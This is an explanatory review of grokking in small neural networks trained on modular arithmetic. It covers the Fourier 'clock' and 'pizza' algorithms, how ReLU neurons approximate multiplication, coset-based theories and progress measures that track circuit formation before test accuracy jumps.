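# Grokking: the circuit explanation, its rivals, and how far the phenomenon is understood

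## What is grokking, and what would it mean to understand it?

Grokking is a large rise in a neural network's test accuracy that comes long after its training accuracy has reached its ceiling. At first the network gets every training example right but does no better than chance on unseen examples. It can stay in that state for thousands of training steps, sometimes hundreds of thousands. Then, with no change to the data or the training procedure, it begins to get the unseen examples right too, and often ends up getting all of them right. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking* after finding it at OpenAI in small networks trained to fill in tables of arithmetic.

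These toy problems are appealing mostly because the experimenter knows the rule in advance, as with a table of sums. Nobody can write down the exact rule that a large language model should have learned, so it is hard to tell whether the model has learned a reusable rule or a correlation that happens to work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls grokking a useful microscope for this reason.

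### How training works

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the experiments discussed here, the network takes a pair of symbols as input and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit counts as the network's answer. Before training, the experimenter splits the examples into two sets. The experimenter uses the training set to adjust the weights, and the test set (which Power and colleagues call the validation set) only to measure how the network does on unseen examples. Accuracy is the share of examples in a given set that the network gets right.

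Accuracy is hard to train on directly because a small change to one weight usually leaves it unchanged. Training instead minimizes a loss, a number that changes smoothly with the weights and is low when the answers are good. The usual choice, cross-entropy, first turns the logits z into probabilities with the softmax formula, p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k). The loss on one example is then −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer, and the training loss is the average over the training set. A network that gives 97 possible answers equal probability has a loss of about 4.6, while one that puts 99% on the right answer every time has a loss of about 0.01. Once every training answer is right, scaling up all the logits lowers the loss further without changing any answer, though the loss never quite reaches zero.

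At each step the training program computes the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Weight decay adds a second pull, shrinking every weight by a small proportion at each step. For a weight w, one step is then

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

where η is the learning rate (the size of the step) and λ is the strength of the decay. AdamW, the training algorithm in most of these experiments, rescales g separately for each weight but keeps the shrinking term as it stands. Power and colleagues mostly used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which takes a thousandth off every weight per step. A weight that the gradient left alone would halve in roughly 700 steps.

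The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights and is the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay reduces it, while minimizing cross-entropy tends to increase it, because larger weights give larger logits.

### The tables and the curves

Each dataset in the OpenAI experiments is a table for an operation on two symbols, a ∘ b = c. Most later work has used modular addition, (a + b) mod p, where the result wraps round to 0 at p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 97, the sum of 60 and 50 is 13. Other tables cover modular subtraction and division, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random share of the cells, called the training fraction, and had it fill in the rest, which they compare to solving a Sudoku.

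The network gets no hint that the symbols are numbers. Each symbol is a separate token with no digits and no place in an order, so any information that 14 follows 13 has to come from the filled cells. Multiplying non-zero numbers mod 97 is therefore the same task for the network as adding numbers mod 96, except that the symbols are renamed.

The network was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. That is more than forty weights for every cell of a 97-by-97 table, which is ample room to store each training answer separately.

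In the run that made the phenomenon famous, the network trained on half of the table for division mod 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, meaning that the network gave the correct unseen answers less and less probability, and only then fell. Power and colleagues ran this experiment without weight decay to emphasise how late generalisation can begin, though most of their other runs used it.

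A delay of that length is an extreme case. The plateau between perfect training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy depends heavily on the fraction of the data used for training. On the permutation table, with 25 to 30% of the cells in the training set, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together and there is no grokking. The network failed to generalise on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y mod 97, it did not do so within the allotted steps even when trained on 95% of the table. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other training methods the group tried.

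The reported length of the delay also depends a little on the accuracies at which researchers count the training and test sets as learned. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that moving the threshold from 95% to 99% can change the figure. This matters when comparing numbers between papers, but the choice of threshold could not account for a gap of several hundred thousand steps.

### Why the result surprised people

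A practitioner who sees perfect training accuracy, chance-level test accuracy and a rising test loss would normally diagnose overfitting and stop the run. In 2022, practitioners were used to small late gains in test accuracy, but not to a climb from chance to perfect accuracy.

Many different settings of the weights fit the training examples. Some are memorising solutions, which fail on unseen examples, and others are general solutions, which are right on both. The training loss is near zero for either kind, so it hardly distinguishes them. It also drives little further change in the weights, because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target (1 for the right answer, 0 for the rest), which is close to zero once the predictions are correct and nearly certain. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, ask what is responsible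 for generalisation if the training loss is not.

The weights can still change after the training loss gets close to zero. The gradients are small but not zero, and their effect can add up over a million steps. Weight decay, where it is used, keeps moving the weights even if the loss is flat. The updates are also noisy when each step uses only a sample of the training set. Most proposed explanations of grokking start from one of these effects.

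### Five things an explanation might explain

"Why does grokking happen?" combines several questions, and researchers who disagree about whether anyone has answered it are often talking about different ones.

- What does the final network compute? An answer is a description of the procedure that turns a and b into the right c, precise enough to check against the weights.
- Why does memorisation come first? A general solution fits the training data too, and with a large training fraction the network finds one almost straight away.
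- Why does the network ever leave the memorising solution, when the training loss gives it so little reason to?
- How long does leaving take? In a sweep of training settings on two arithmetic tables, Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured delays from 100 steps to more than 100,000. An answer should say which quantities set the figure, and ideally give a formula.
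- When will grokking occur in a new setting? Here the test is prediction, made before the run, for a task or a type of network that nobody has tried.

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. A complete account of a finished network's arithmetic would not explain why it took 10,000 steps to appear, and an accurate formula for the delay would not show what the network does with its inputs. Kataria complains that studies of network internals have identified what happens during the transition but have not explained its timing. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, suggest that the formation of circuits governs what the network learns and the slow fall of the weight norm governs when it generalises. (A circuit is a part of the network's weights and activations that carries out an identifiable computation.) They present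 the link between circuit formation and the weight norm as a correlation in time, since they did not intervene on the circuits themselves.

The question of why a network leaves the memorising solution can be divided in two. *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, an online forum discussion, asks separately why the general solution comes after memorisation instead of alongside it, and why it appears suddenly.

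Predicting new settings may be the hardest of the five, because grokking may not be a single phenomenon. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that the delay can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar. If so, an account of grokking could be entirely right about modular addition and explain little about another task whose test curve also jumps late.

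### Who says that grokking is understood

The strongest claim to understand grokking comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it grokked after around 10,000 passes through the training data. They reported that they had "fully" reverse-engineered the trained network's algorithm, which converts addition into rotation about a circle. They then used the algorithm to build measurements that change steadily while test accuracy is still flat, and wrote that these were enough to understand grokking for this task.

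That wording is narrower than the paper's reputation. It covers one task, and in the same passage the group concedes that it had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Nanda added, in a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the forum post that preceded the paper, that even this model had "some details we didn't fully understand".

Welch Labs' educational video *The most complex model we actually understand* (December 2025) presents a broader-sounding version of the claim to a popular audience. It explains the modular addition network, from the accidental discovery of grokking at OpenAI to the trigonometry inside the network. However, the title's claim is about the model, and someone could accept it fully and still think the delay is unexplained. The video's notes also record a small disagreement with Nanda and colleagues, who had placed the network's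 multiplication of waves in the later layer of neurons. Welch Labs found more evidence that it happens in the attention layer.

Other recent work starts from the opposite premise. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, open by saying that the phenomenon "remains poorly understood", and they partly blame earlier experiments that changed the architecture, the training algorithm and the regularisation (weight decay and similar restraints) all at once. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) found no existing result that tightly bounded the delay, and proposes a law that would make grokking a predictable consequence of training with regularisation. It therefore also claims some understanding of grokking, but of its timing rather than of the algorithm the network learns.

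The broadest survey of the field is by Bertolotti and Cazzola, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in June 2026. They started with 241 articles that cite the OpenAI paper and mention grokking in the title or abstract, kept 45, and followed references from those to find more papers. They sort the proposed explanations under eleven headings.

| Mechanism in the survey | The idea |
|---|---|
| Stumbling in the dark | Noise moves the weights about among solutions that fit the training data until they land on a general one |
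| LU mechanism | General solutions lie in a band of moderate weight norm, and weight decay brings the network there slowly |
| Slingshot | The last layer's norm grows in bursts that throw the weights into a new region |
| Kernel and rich regimes | The network first fits the data with nearly fixed internal features and changes those features later |
| Low complexity | The network moves from a complicated solution to a simpler one |
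| Competing sub-networks | A dense part of the network memorises, and a sparse part later takes over |
| Maximal margin | Training slowly widens the gap between right and wrong answers |
| Different convergence rates | Training loss simply falls faster than test loss, even in linear models |
| Detour states | Some runs pass through intermediate states that hold them up |
| Good representation | Generalisation waits until the network has arranged its symbols in an orderly way |
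| Numerical stability | Rounding errors in the softmax stall the gradient |

This scheme lists the reverse-engineering by Nanda and colleagues as evidence for competing sub-networks, one of its eleven entries. Bertolotti and Cazzola conclude that no single mechanism fully explains the behaviour, and suggest that several may act together or at different stages of the same run. For example, a network might memorise early because its features are still nearly fixed, and later abandon the memorised solution because weight decay penalises it.

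Some of the findings they collect are harder to reconcile. Their table of observations cites three papers for the claim that weight decay is necessary for generalisation and eight for the claim that it is not.

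## What does a network compute once it has grokked modular addition?

A network that has grokked modular addition places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation, as on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. It uses several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. Nanda and colleagues call this the Fourier multiplication algorithm, after Fourier analysis, the mathematics of splitting a signal into waves.

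### The algorithm step by step

Each circle has a whole-number frequency k, and the network puts the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. With k = 1, the numbers are in their usual order around the circle. With k = 2, each angle doubles, so for p = 7 the order becomes 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The computation then has four steps.

1. The network looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), the coordinates of a and b on the circle. It does this for each of its key frequencies, the few values of k that it uses.
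2. It turns these into the coordinates of the sum with two trigonometric identities: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. It adds up the scores from all the key frequencies to get the logit for c.

The wrap-around at p needs no separate step, because a full turn brings a point back to where it started. Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can hold. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and much of the later research is about how networks do this multiplication.

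Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so that the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 sits at about 154° with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 5 sits at about 257° with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give (0.62, 0.78) for the sum, which is the position of 1, at about 51°. The scores are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
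| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 1, scores 1, and its neighbours, 0 and 2, each score 0.62. On the second circle, the neighbours of 1 are 4 and 5, which scored poorly on the first. No wrong answer is close to 1 on both circles, so the right answer totals 2 and every other answer totals at most 0.40.

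One frequency would be enough to get every answer right when p is prime, because the correct c always has the highest score. But the training loss also depends on how far that score is above the others. A network would have to multiply the frequency-1 scores by about 27 to put the correct answer 10 above every other answer, while it would have to multiply the combined scores by a little over 6.

The crowding is worse at p = 113. Nanda and colleagues point out that at frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. An answer that is 16 too high scores well at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961) but scores −0.56 at frequency 52.

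### The evidence in the main model

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in their one-layer transformer for addition mod 113. Their main tool was the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of 113 numbers as the sum of a constant and waves at 56 frequencies. They applied it first to the embeddings, the lists of 128 numbers that the network uses to represent the symbols. The symbols come with no order, so there was no obvious reason for the embeddings to form waves unless waves helped with the task. The embeddings had appreciable strength at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

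The same five key frequencies appear at the output. The weights from the network's 512 neurons to its 113 logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the total norm. The group then measured the neurons' activity along each pattern. For the cosine at frequency 14, they got 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). The identity in step 2 requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the measured coefficients differ in size by about 2%. Over the ten patterns, the identities explained 93 to 98% of the variance across inputs.

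Most individual neurons are simple too. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from waves of one frequency and products of two such waves explained more than 85% of the variance. A weighted sum of the five cosines, with five adjustable coefficients, explained 95% of the variance across more than 1.4 million logits.

A formula can fit well and still miss the important part of the computation, so the group also ran ablations, removing or replacing pieces of the network and measuring the loss again.

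| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms of those formulas | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten patterns of neuron activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
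| Remove only those ten patterns | 5.27 |

The last row shows that without the ten patterns, the network does worse than if it gave all 113 answers equal probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. The improvements in the middle rows are tiny in absolute terms because the intact network already gives the right answer nearly all the probability, but they suggest that the part of the network the algorithm leaves out is mostly noise.

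Four repeat runs from different random starting weights gave the same result, with three or four key frequencies in each run, though the set of frequencies differed. The group also varied the training fraction and tried two-layer networks, p = 53 and p = 109. They concluded that every network that trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm.

The cosines fit some runs less well. In the run trained on 80% of the table, which had just two key frequencies, they explained 64% of the logit variance. In networks trained with mild dropout (switching off random neurons during training) instead of weight decay, they explained 71 to 74%, and the embeddings did not concentrate on a few frequencies.

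### Clocks and pizzas

The main gap in this account is how the network does the multiplication in step 2. A transformer could do it in the attention layer or in the layer of ReLU neurons that follows. The attention layer averages information about a and b using weights that also depend on a and b, so weight times content is the right kind of product. Each ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, which does not involve multiplying one input by another.

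Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads (units that work in parallel) multiplied waves, one head at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The remaining two heads only strengthened the waves. The neurons would then have to compute the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, and the paper does not explain how ReLU neurons could do this.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition mod 59. In some of them, they fixed the attention weights so that the network always combined a and b equally, which left attention unable to multiply. These networks still reached perfect test accuracy, by another method.

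With equal attention, the neurons receive the midpoint between a and b on the circle. For the cosine coordinate,

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the sine coordinate has the same form. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, at the angle w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The regions closest to each line look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, and they call the earlier one the clock.

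The line gives half the angle that step 3 needs, so the network must double it. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. When they lie on opposite sides of the circle, the factor is zero. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. A prime p has no exact opposites, but the near-opposites still get weak scores.

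That weakness distinguishes the two algorithms. When Zhong and colleagues cut a fixed-attention network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of answers right and failed at particular values of a − b. With three circles it got 91.4%. A normal transformer cut down to three circles got 100%, and its accuracy on a single circle did not depend on a − b. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits on one circle at a time, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

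They then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two extremes. One-layer networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention strength increased, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, on different circles.

Many of their networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that Zhong and colleagues counted as circular, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12%. Some of the others had embeddings arranged along a line or a three-dimensional curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity and cites seven studies for it, including the one by Zhong and colleagues. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026)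 also reports periodic structure in a very different kind of model, which generates its output by removing noise.

Part of the conflict may come from how strict the test was. It required the four main directions of variation among the embeddings to match single waves almost perfectly, on average. A network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail, even if it later used both in the ordinary way. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular networks for later study.

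### How ReLU neurons multiply

Andrey Gromov's *Grokking Modular Arithmetic* (2023) had already given weights that solve modular addition in an easier case, where each neuron squares its input. Swaroop's *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reproduces the construction. Each neuron has a frequency w and two random phases, φ and θ. Its input is cos A + cos B, where A = wa − φ and B = wb − θ, and its output weight for the answer c is cos(wc − φ − θ).

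Squaring the input produces the term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The cos(A + B) part contains the sum a + b, shifted by the same phase as the output weight. When many neurons with different phases add their outputs, this part adds up to a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)), while all the other terms average out to zero. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), the construction implements the Fourier algorithm in the limit of infinitely many neurons.

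In practice a few hundred neurons are enough. Swaroop built such networks for p = 97 without any training, and 128 squaring neurons got 99.97% of sums right. With ReLU neurons and the same kind of weights, 128 got 75% right and 512 got 99.99%. So a ReLU layer can compute the sums even though no single neuron in it multiplies, but it needs more neurons than a squaring layer.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out why, for trained networks with fixed attention. They found that nearly every neuron works at one main frequency, and that the phase of its output weights is twice the phase of its input. Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, the neurons at one frequency then add up to an approximation of an integral:

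∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle. The left side contains the half-angle from the pizza algorithm, and the right side is the score from step 3. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, as in a schoolbook estimate of an integral, and its phase sets where the rectangle stands. The doubled phase in the output weights is what turns the half-angle into the full one.

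In Yip and colleagues' main network, which had 512 neurons and four key frequencies, the rectangle approximation differed from the true integral by 3 to 5%. They also derived an upper bound on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input, but that bound is much larger, at 48 to 70%. They say they do not completely understand the numerical integration.

They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and its output. Of those, 78 followed the phase-doubling rule closely at all their key frequencies, and 54 had phases spread evenly by their measure. The integral was accurate to within 10% in 82% of the cases they checked in these 100 networks. It therefore describes most of these networks well, but a sizeable minority only loosely or not at all.

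Later work supports the phase rule more firmly than the exact shape of the waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the doubled phase in plain two-layer networks and describes the summing of neurons as a majority vote. Swaroop trained similar networks on 30% of the table for p = 97, with separate input weights for a and b. In about 233 of the 256 neurons, the output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases, the general form of the doubling rule.

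The input weights were close to square waves, which jump between one high and one low value. In the networks Swaroop built by hand, square input waves worked slightly better than cosines for ReLU neurons, but the difference hardly matters to the algorithm. When Swaroop replaced all the weights of the trained networks with idealised waves of the same frequencies and phases, accuracy stayed above 99.9% with either shape at the input. With tanh neurons, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, the phases matched only up to a half-turn, and the same replacement reduced accuracy to about 1%. Swaroop takes this to mean that those networks use a somewhat different algorithm, but does not identify it.

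### One algorithm or several?

If Zhong and colleagues are right, two networks that give identical answers can compute them in different ways, depending on details of the architecture. This would be bad news for interpretability researchers, who hope that findings from one network carry over to others.

The logits are a poor guide to which algorithm a network uses. Yip and colleagues studied networks with fixed attention, which should use the pizza algorithm. Yet the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their main network's logits, and the pizza formula only 86%. They traced this to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave favours the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite, where the pizza algorithm is weak, so the combined logits resemble those of a clock. Zhong and colleagues had also seen the extra circles at this frequency, but thought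 they played no significant role in the final predictions.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), arguing that the two kinds of network are nearly the same. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained models and examined the inputs to neurons of a single frequency. In both the clock and pizza models, more than 99% of the variation lay in a flat disc of midpoints, whereas a true clock would have produced points on the rim. Across hundreds of networks they trained themselves, the statistics for normal and fixed attention were very close, though still distinguishable. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

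They did find a different arrangement in networks that feed a and b to the neurons side by side instead of adding them first. In these networks, the neurons' inputs keep both positions and form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc, so they count the two as members of one family.

Their conclusion may not hold for the network with p = 113. They trained on 90% of the pairs for p = 59, with very light weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues used 30% and much stronger decay. Training on 90% of the pairs usually produces little or no plateau, so many of the p = 59 networks may never have grokked. The Welch Labs evidence that the p = 113 network multiplies in its attention layer also conflicts with that conclusion. It is still unsettled where that network does its multiplying.

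*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground at a more abstract level. It bases its account on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. Mathematicians call each list a coset.

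A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors that would sort the numbers into exact groups, but each frequency still groups them approximately. At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart are neighbours on the circle, which is why an answer 8 too high scored 0.998. A neuron at this frequency that responds strongly to 40 will respond almost as strongly to 32 and 48. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that are close together on the circle an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and the sets for different frequencies overlap at the right answer.

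This view gives an estimate of how many frequencies a network needs. For a modulus n, they prove that m random frequencies put the right answer more than δm ahead of every rival, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With n = 113, an even chance of success and δ = 0.1, the right side is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough, consistent with the three to five in Nanda and colleagues' runs. The required number grows only logarithmically with n, and McCracken and colleagues found roughly logarithmic growth in trained networks too. When the modulus was 66, which, unlike 113, is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, as the theory would suggest.

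The drawback of this unification is that the template is very broad. A network fits it if it uses a handful of frequencies and has neurons that respond to different approximate cosets, which is true of both the clock and the pizza. Fitting the template therefore doesn't establish which of the two a given network uses.

Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cuts the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. They also say they do not know how many neurons each frequency requires. Given these gaps, the statement in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) that addition "has been fully reverse-engineered" is a bit strong. The use of waves and phases is about as well established as anything in this field, at least for networks with circular embeddings,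 but the details of how particular networks combine them are less certain.

### Other operations

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining its elements that satisfies certain conditions. The ways of reordering some objects, called permutations, also form a group, where combining two permutations means doing one after the other. Researchers disagree about how far the algorithm for modular addition carries over to other groups.

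Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that the algorithm above generalizes to all groups. As McCracken and colleagues describe the proposal, the network represents each element by a linear operation and composes the operations. In modular addition, these operations are rotations. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then analyzed networks trained on permutations under the same conditions, and reported that the networks use a method based on cosets. For example, of the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, the 24 that bring a given object to the front form a coset.

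McCracken and colleagues say that this refuted the general claim, but their own theory is built on cosets, so they are not neutral. They conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but concede that they have not studied groups between the extremes of modular addition and permutations. Wilson Wu and colleagues have since returned to the problem in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024).

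*The Discrete-Log Clock* finds that networks trained on multiplication mod p have a similar structure to those trained on addition, once the numbers are reordered. Every non-zero number mod 7, for instance, is a power of 3: 3 is 3¹, 5 is 3⁵ and 1 is 3⁶. To multiply 3 by 5, one can add the exponents 1 and 5 to get 6, and 3⁶ is 1, which is 15 mod 7. With the numbers arranged by exponent instead of by size, the embeddings reduce to a few frequencies and the neurons fall into clean groups. Earlier studies found that multiplication networks used waves of every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. The paper attributes this to the use of waves that run through the numbers in order of size.

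## What changes inside the network before test accuracy rises?

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the network built most of its wave-based circuit during the plateau, while it was still failing on unseen sums. Other researchers have since found similar hidden changes in other networks, though not always so early. Researchers have struggled to show that these changes cause the later jump in test accuracy.

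### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the Gini coefficient

Nanda and colleagues tracked how the circuit formed by using the finished network's five key frequencies to analyze the training run. At each point in the run, they wrote the logits as a sum of waves in a and b and computed three progress measures.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the logits keep only their constant term and the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms at the key frequencies. It is low if the general circuit would work well on its own.
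- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when the logits lose the key frequencies and keep everything else. A memorising solution should be spread over many frequencies and barely suffer. A network that relies on the general circuit for its training answers will do badly.
- **The Gini coefficient**, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly the weights are divided among the frequencies. It is 0 if every frequency has the same strength and approaches 1 if a few have nearly all of it. The group computed it for the embeddings and for the weights from neurons to logits.

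The curves divide the run into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Nearly flat |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high | Rises slowly |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly | Rises sharply |

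Training loss stayed close to zero throughout circuit formation, but excluded loss rose, which means that the network relied more and more on the key frequencies to answer the training examples. The sum of squared weights fell during this phase and fell faster during cleanup, which is why Nanda and colleagues link both phases to weight decay. When they trained a network without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network did not grok.

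Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, after the general circuit has formed. On an unseen pair, the logits are the circuit's scores plus the memorising solution's contribution, which is more or less noise. Suppose the circuit scores the right answer 5 above each of the 112 wrong ones, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. The noise will usually lift some wrong answer above the right one, which comes top only about 11% of the time. If the noise shrinks to a standard deviation of 1 and the circuit doesn't change, the right answer comes top about 99% of the time. Restricted loss is measured with the noise removed, so it can be low long before test loss is.

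Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the circuit is not quite finished when cleanup begins. In all five runs with different random starting weights, memorisation was over by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied.

### A few neurons take over from many

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a similar displacement on sparse parity, a task that doesn't involve waves. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, which the network has to identify. Merrill et al. trained a single layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples, with weight decay.

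To find out which neurons mattered, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights until removing another would have changed a prediction. The remaining set shrank by orders of magnitude as the network began to generalise, ending at six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of the three relevant inputs its own neuron, and the researchers also worked out a six-neuron solution by hand, so they speculate that the networks use solutions like these. A four-neuron solution also exists, but training did not produce it.

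The neurons that ended up in the small group had about the same average norm as the others until shortly before test accuracy jumped. Their norm then grew rapidly while the other neurons' norms decayed, and at the jump the small group alone began to reproduce the whole network's test predictions. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a sparse subnetwork and a dense one. They think the norm growth probably causes the switch, but they did not test this by intervening on the norms.

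This supports the idea that one solution displaces another more than it supports a long hidden build-up, at least if the build-up would be visible in the norms.

Merrill and colleagues also warn that the dense network is not strictly memorising. They trained a transformer on modular addition and found that, before it grokked, its test accuracy matched the share of unseen pairs whose reverse was in the training set. A network that had trained on 3 + 5 could already solve 5 + 3. On modular division, where order matters, test accuracy before grokking was near zero.

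### Why waves appear at all

Progress measures track a circuit as it grows, but they do not explain why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes this criticism of reverse-engineering work in general, and derives the choice of frequencies from the distribution of the training data. He et al. explain in detail why waves arise in a two-layer network that adds its representations of a and b before passing them to the neurons.

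Their account of the finished network starts from a single neuron with frequency w, input phase φ and output phase 2φ. If the neuron squares its input, its contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the square brackets is the useful score. The other two make each neuron favour some wrong answers of its own, but they cancel across neurons with evenly spread phases, as in Gromov's construction. This is the majority vote. With equal numbers of neurons at every frequency, they prove that the logits are proportional to

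−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)[c = 2a] + (p/4)[c = 2b]

where a bracket is 1 if the equation holds mod p and 0 if it does not. With p = 23, a = 3 and b = 5, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5. The answers 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all the others score −1. The two false peaks come from the cos² factor, the same weakness that affects the pizza algorithm. They are always lower than the true peak, and the softmax makes them negligible once the weights are large enough.

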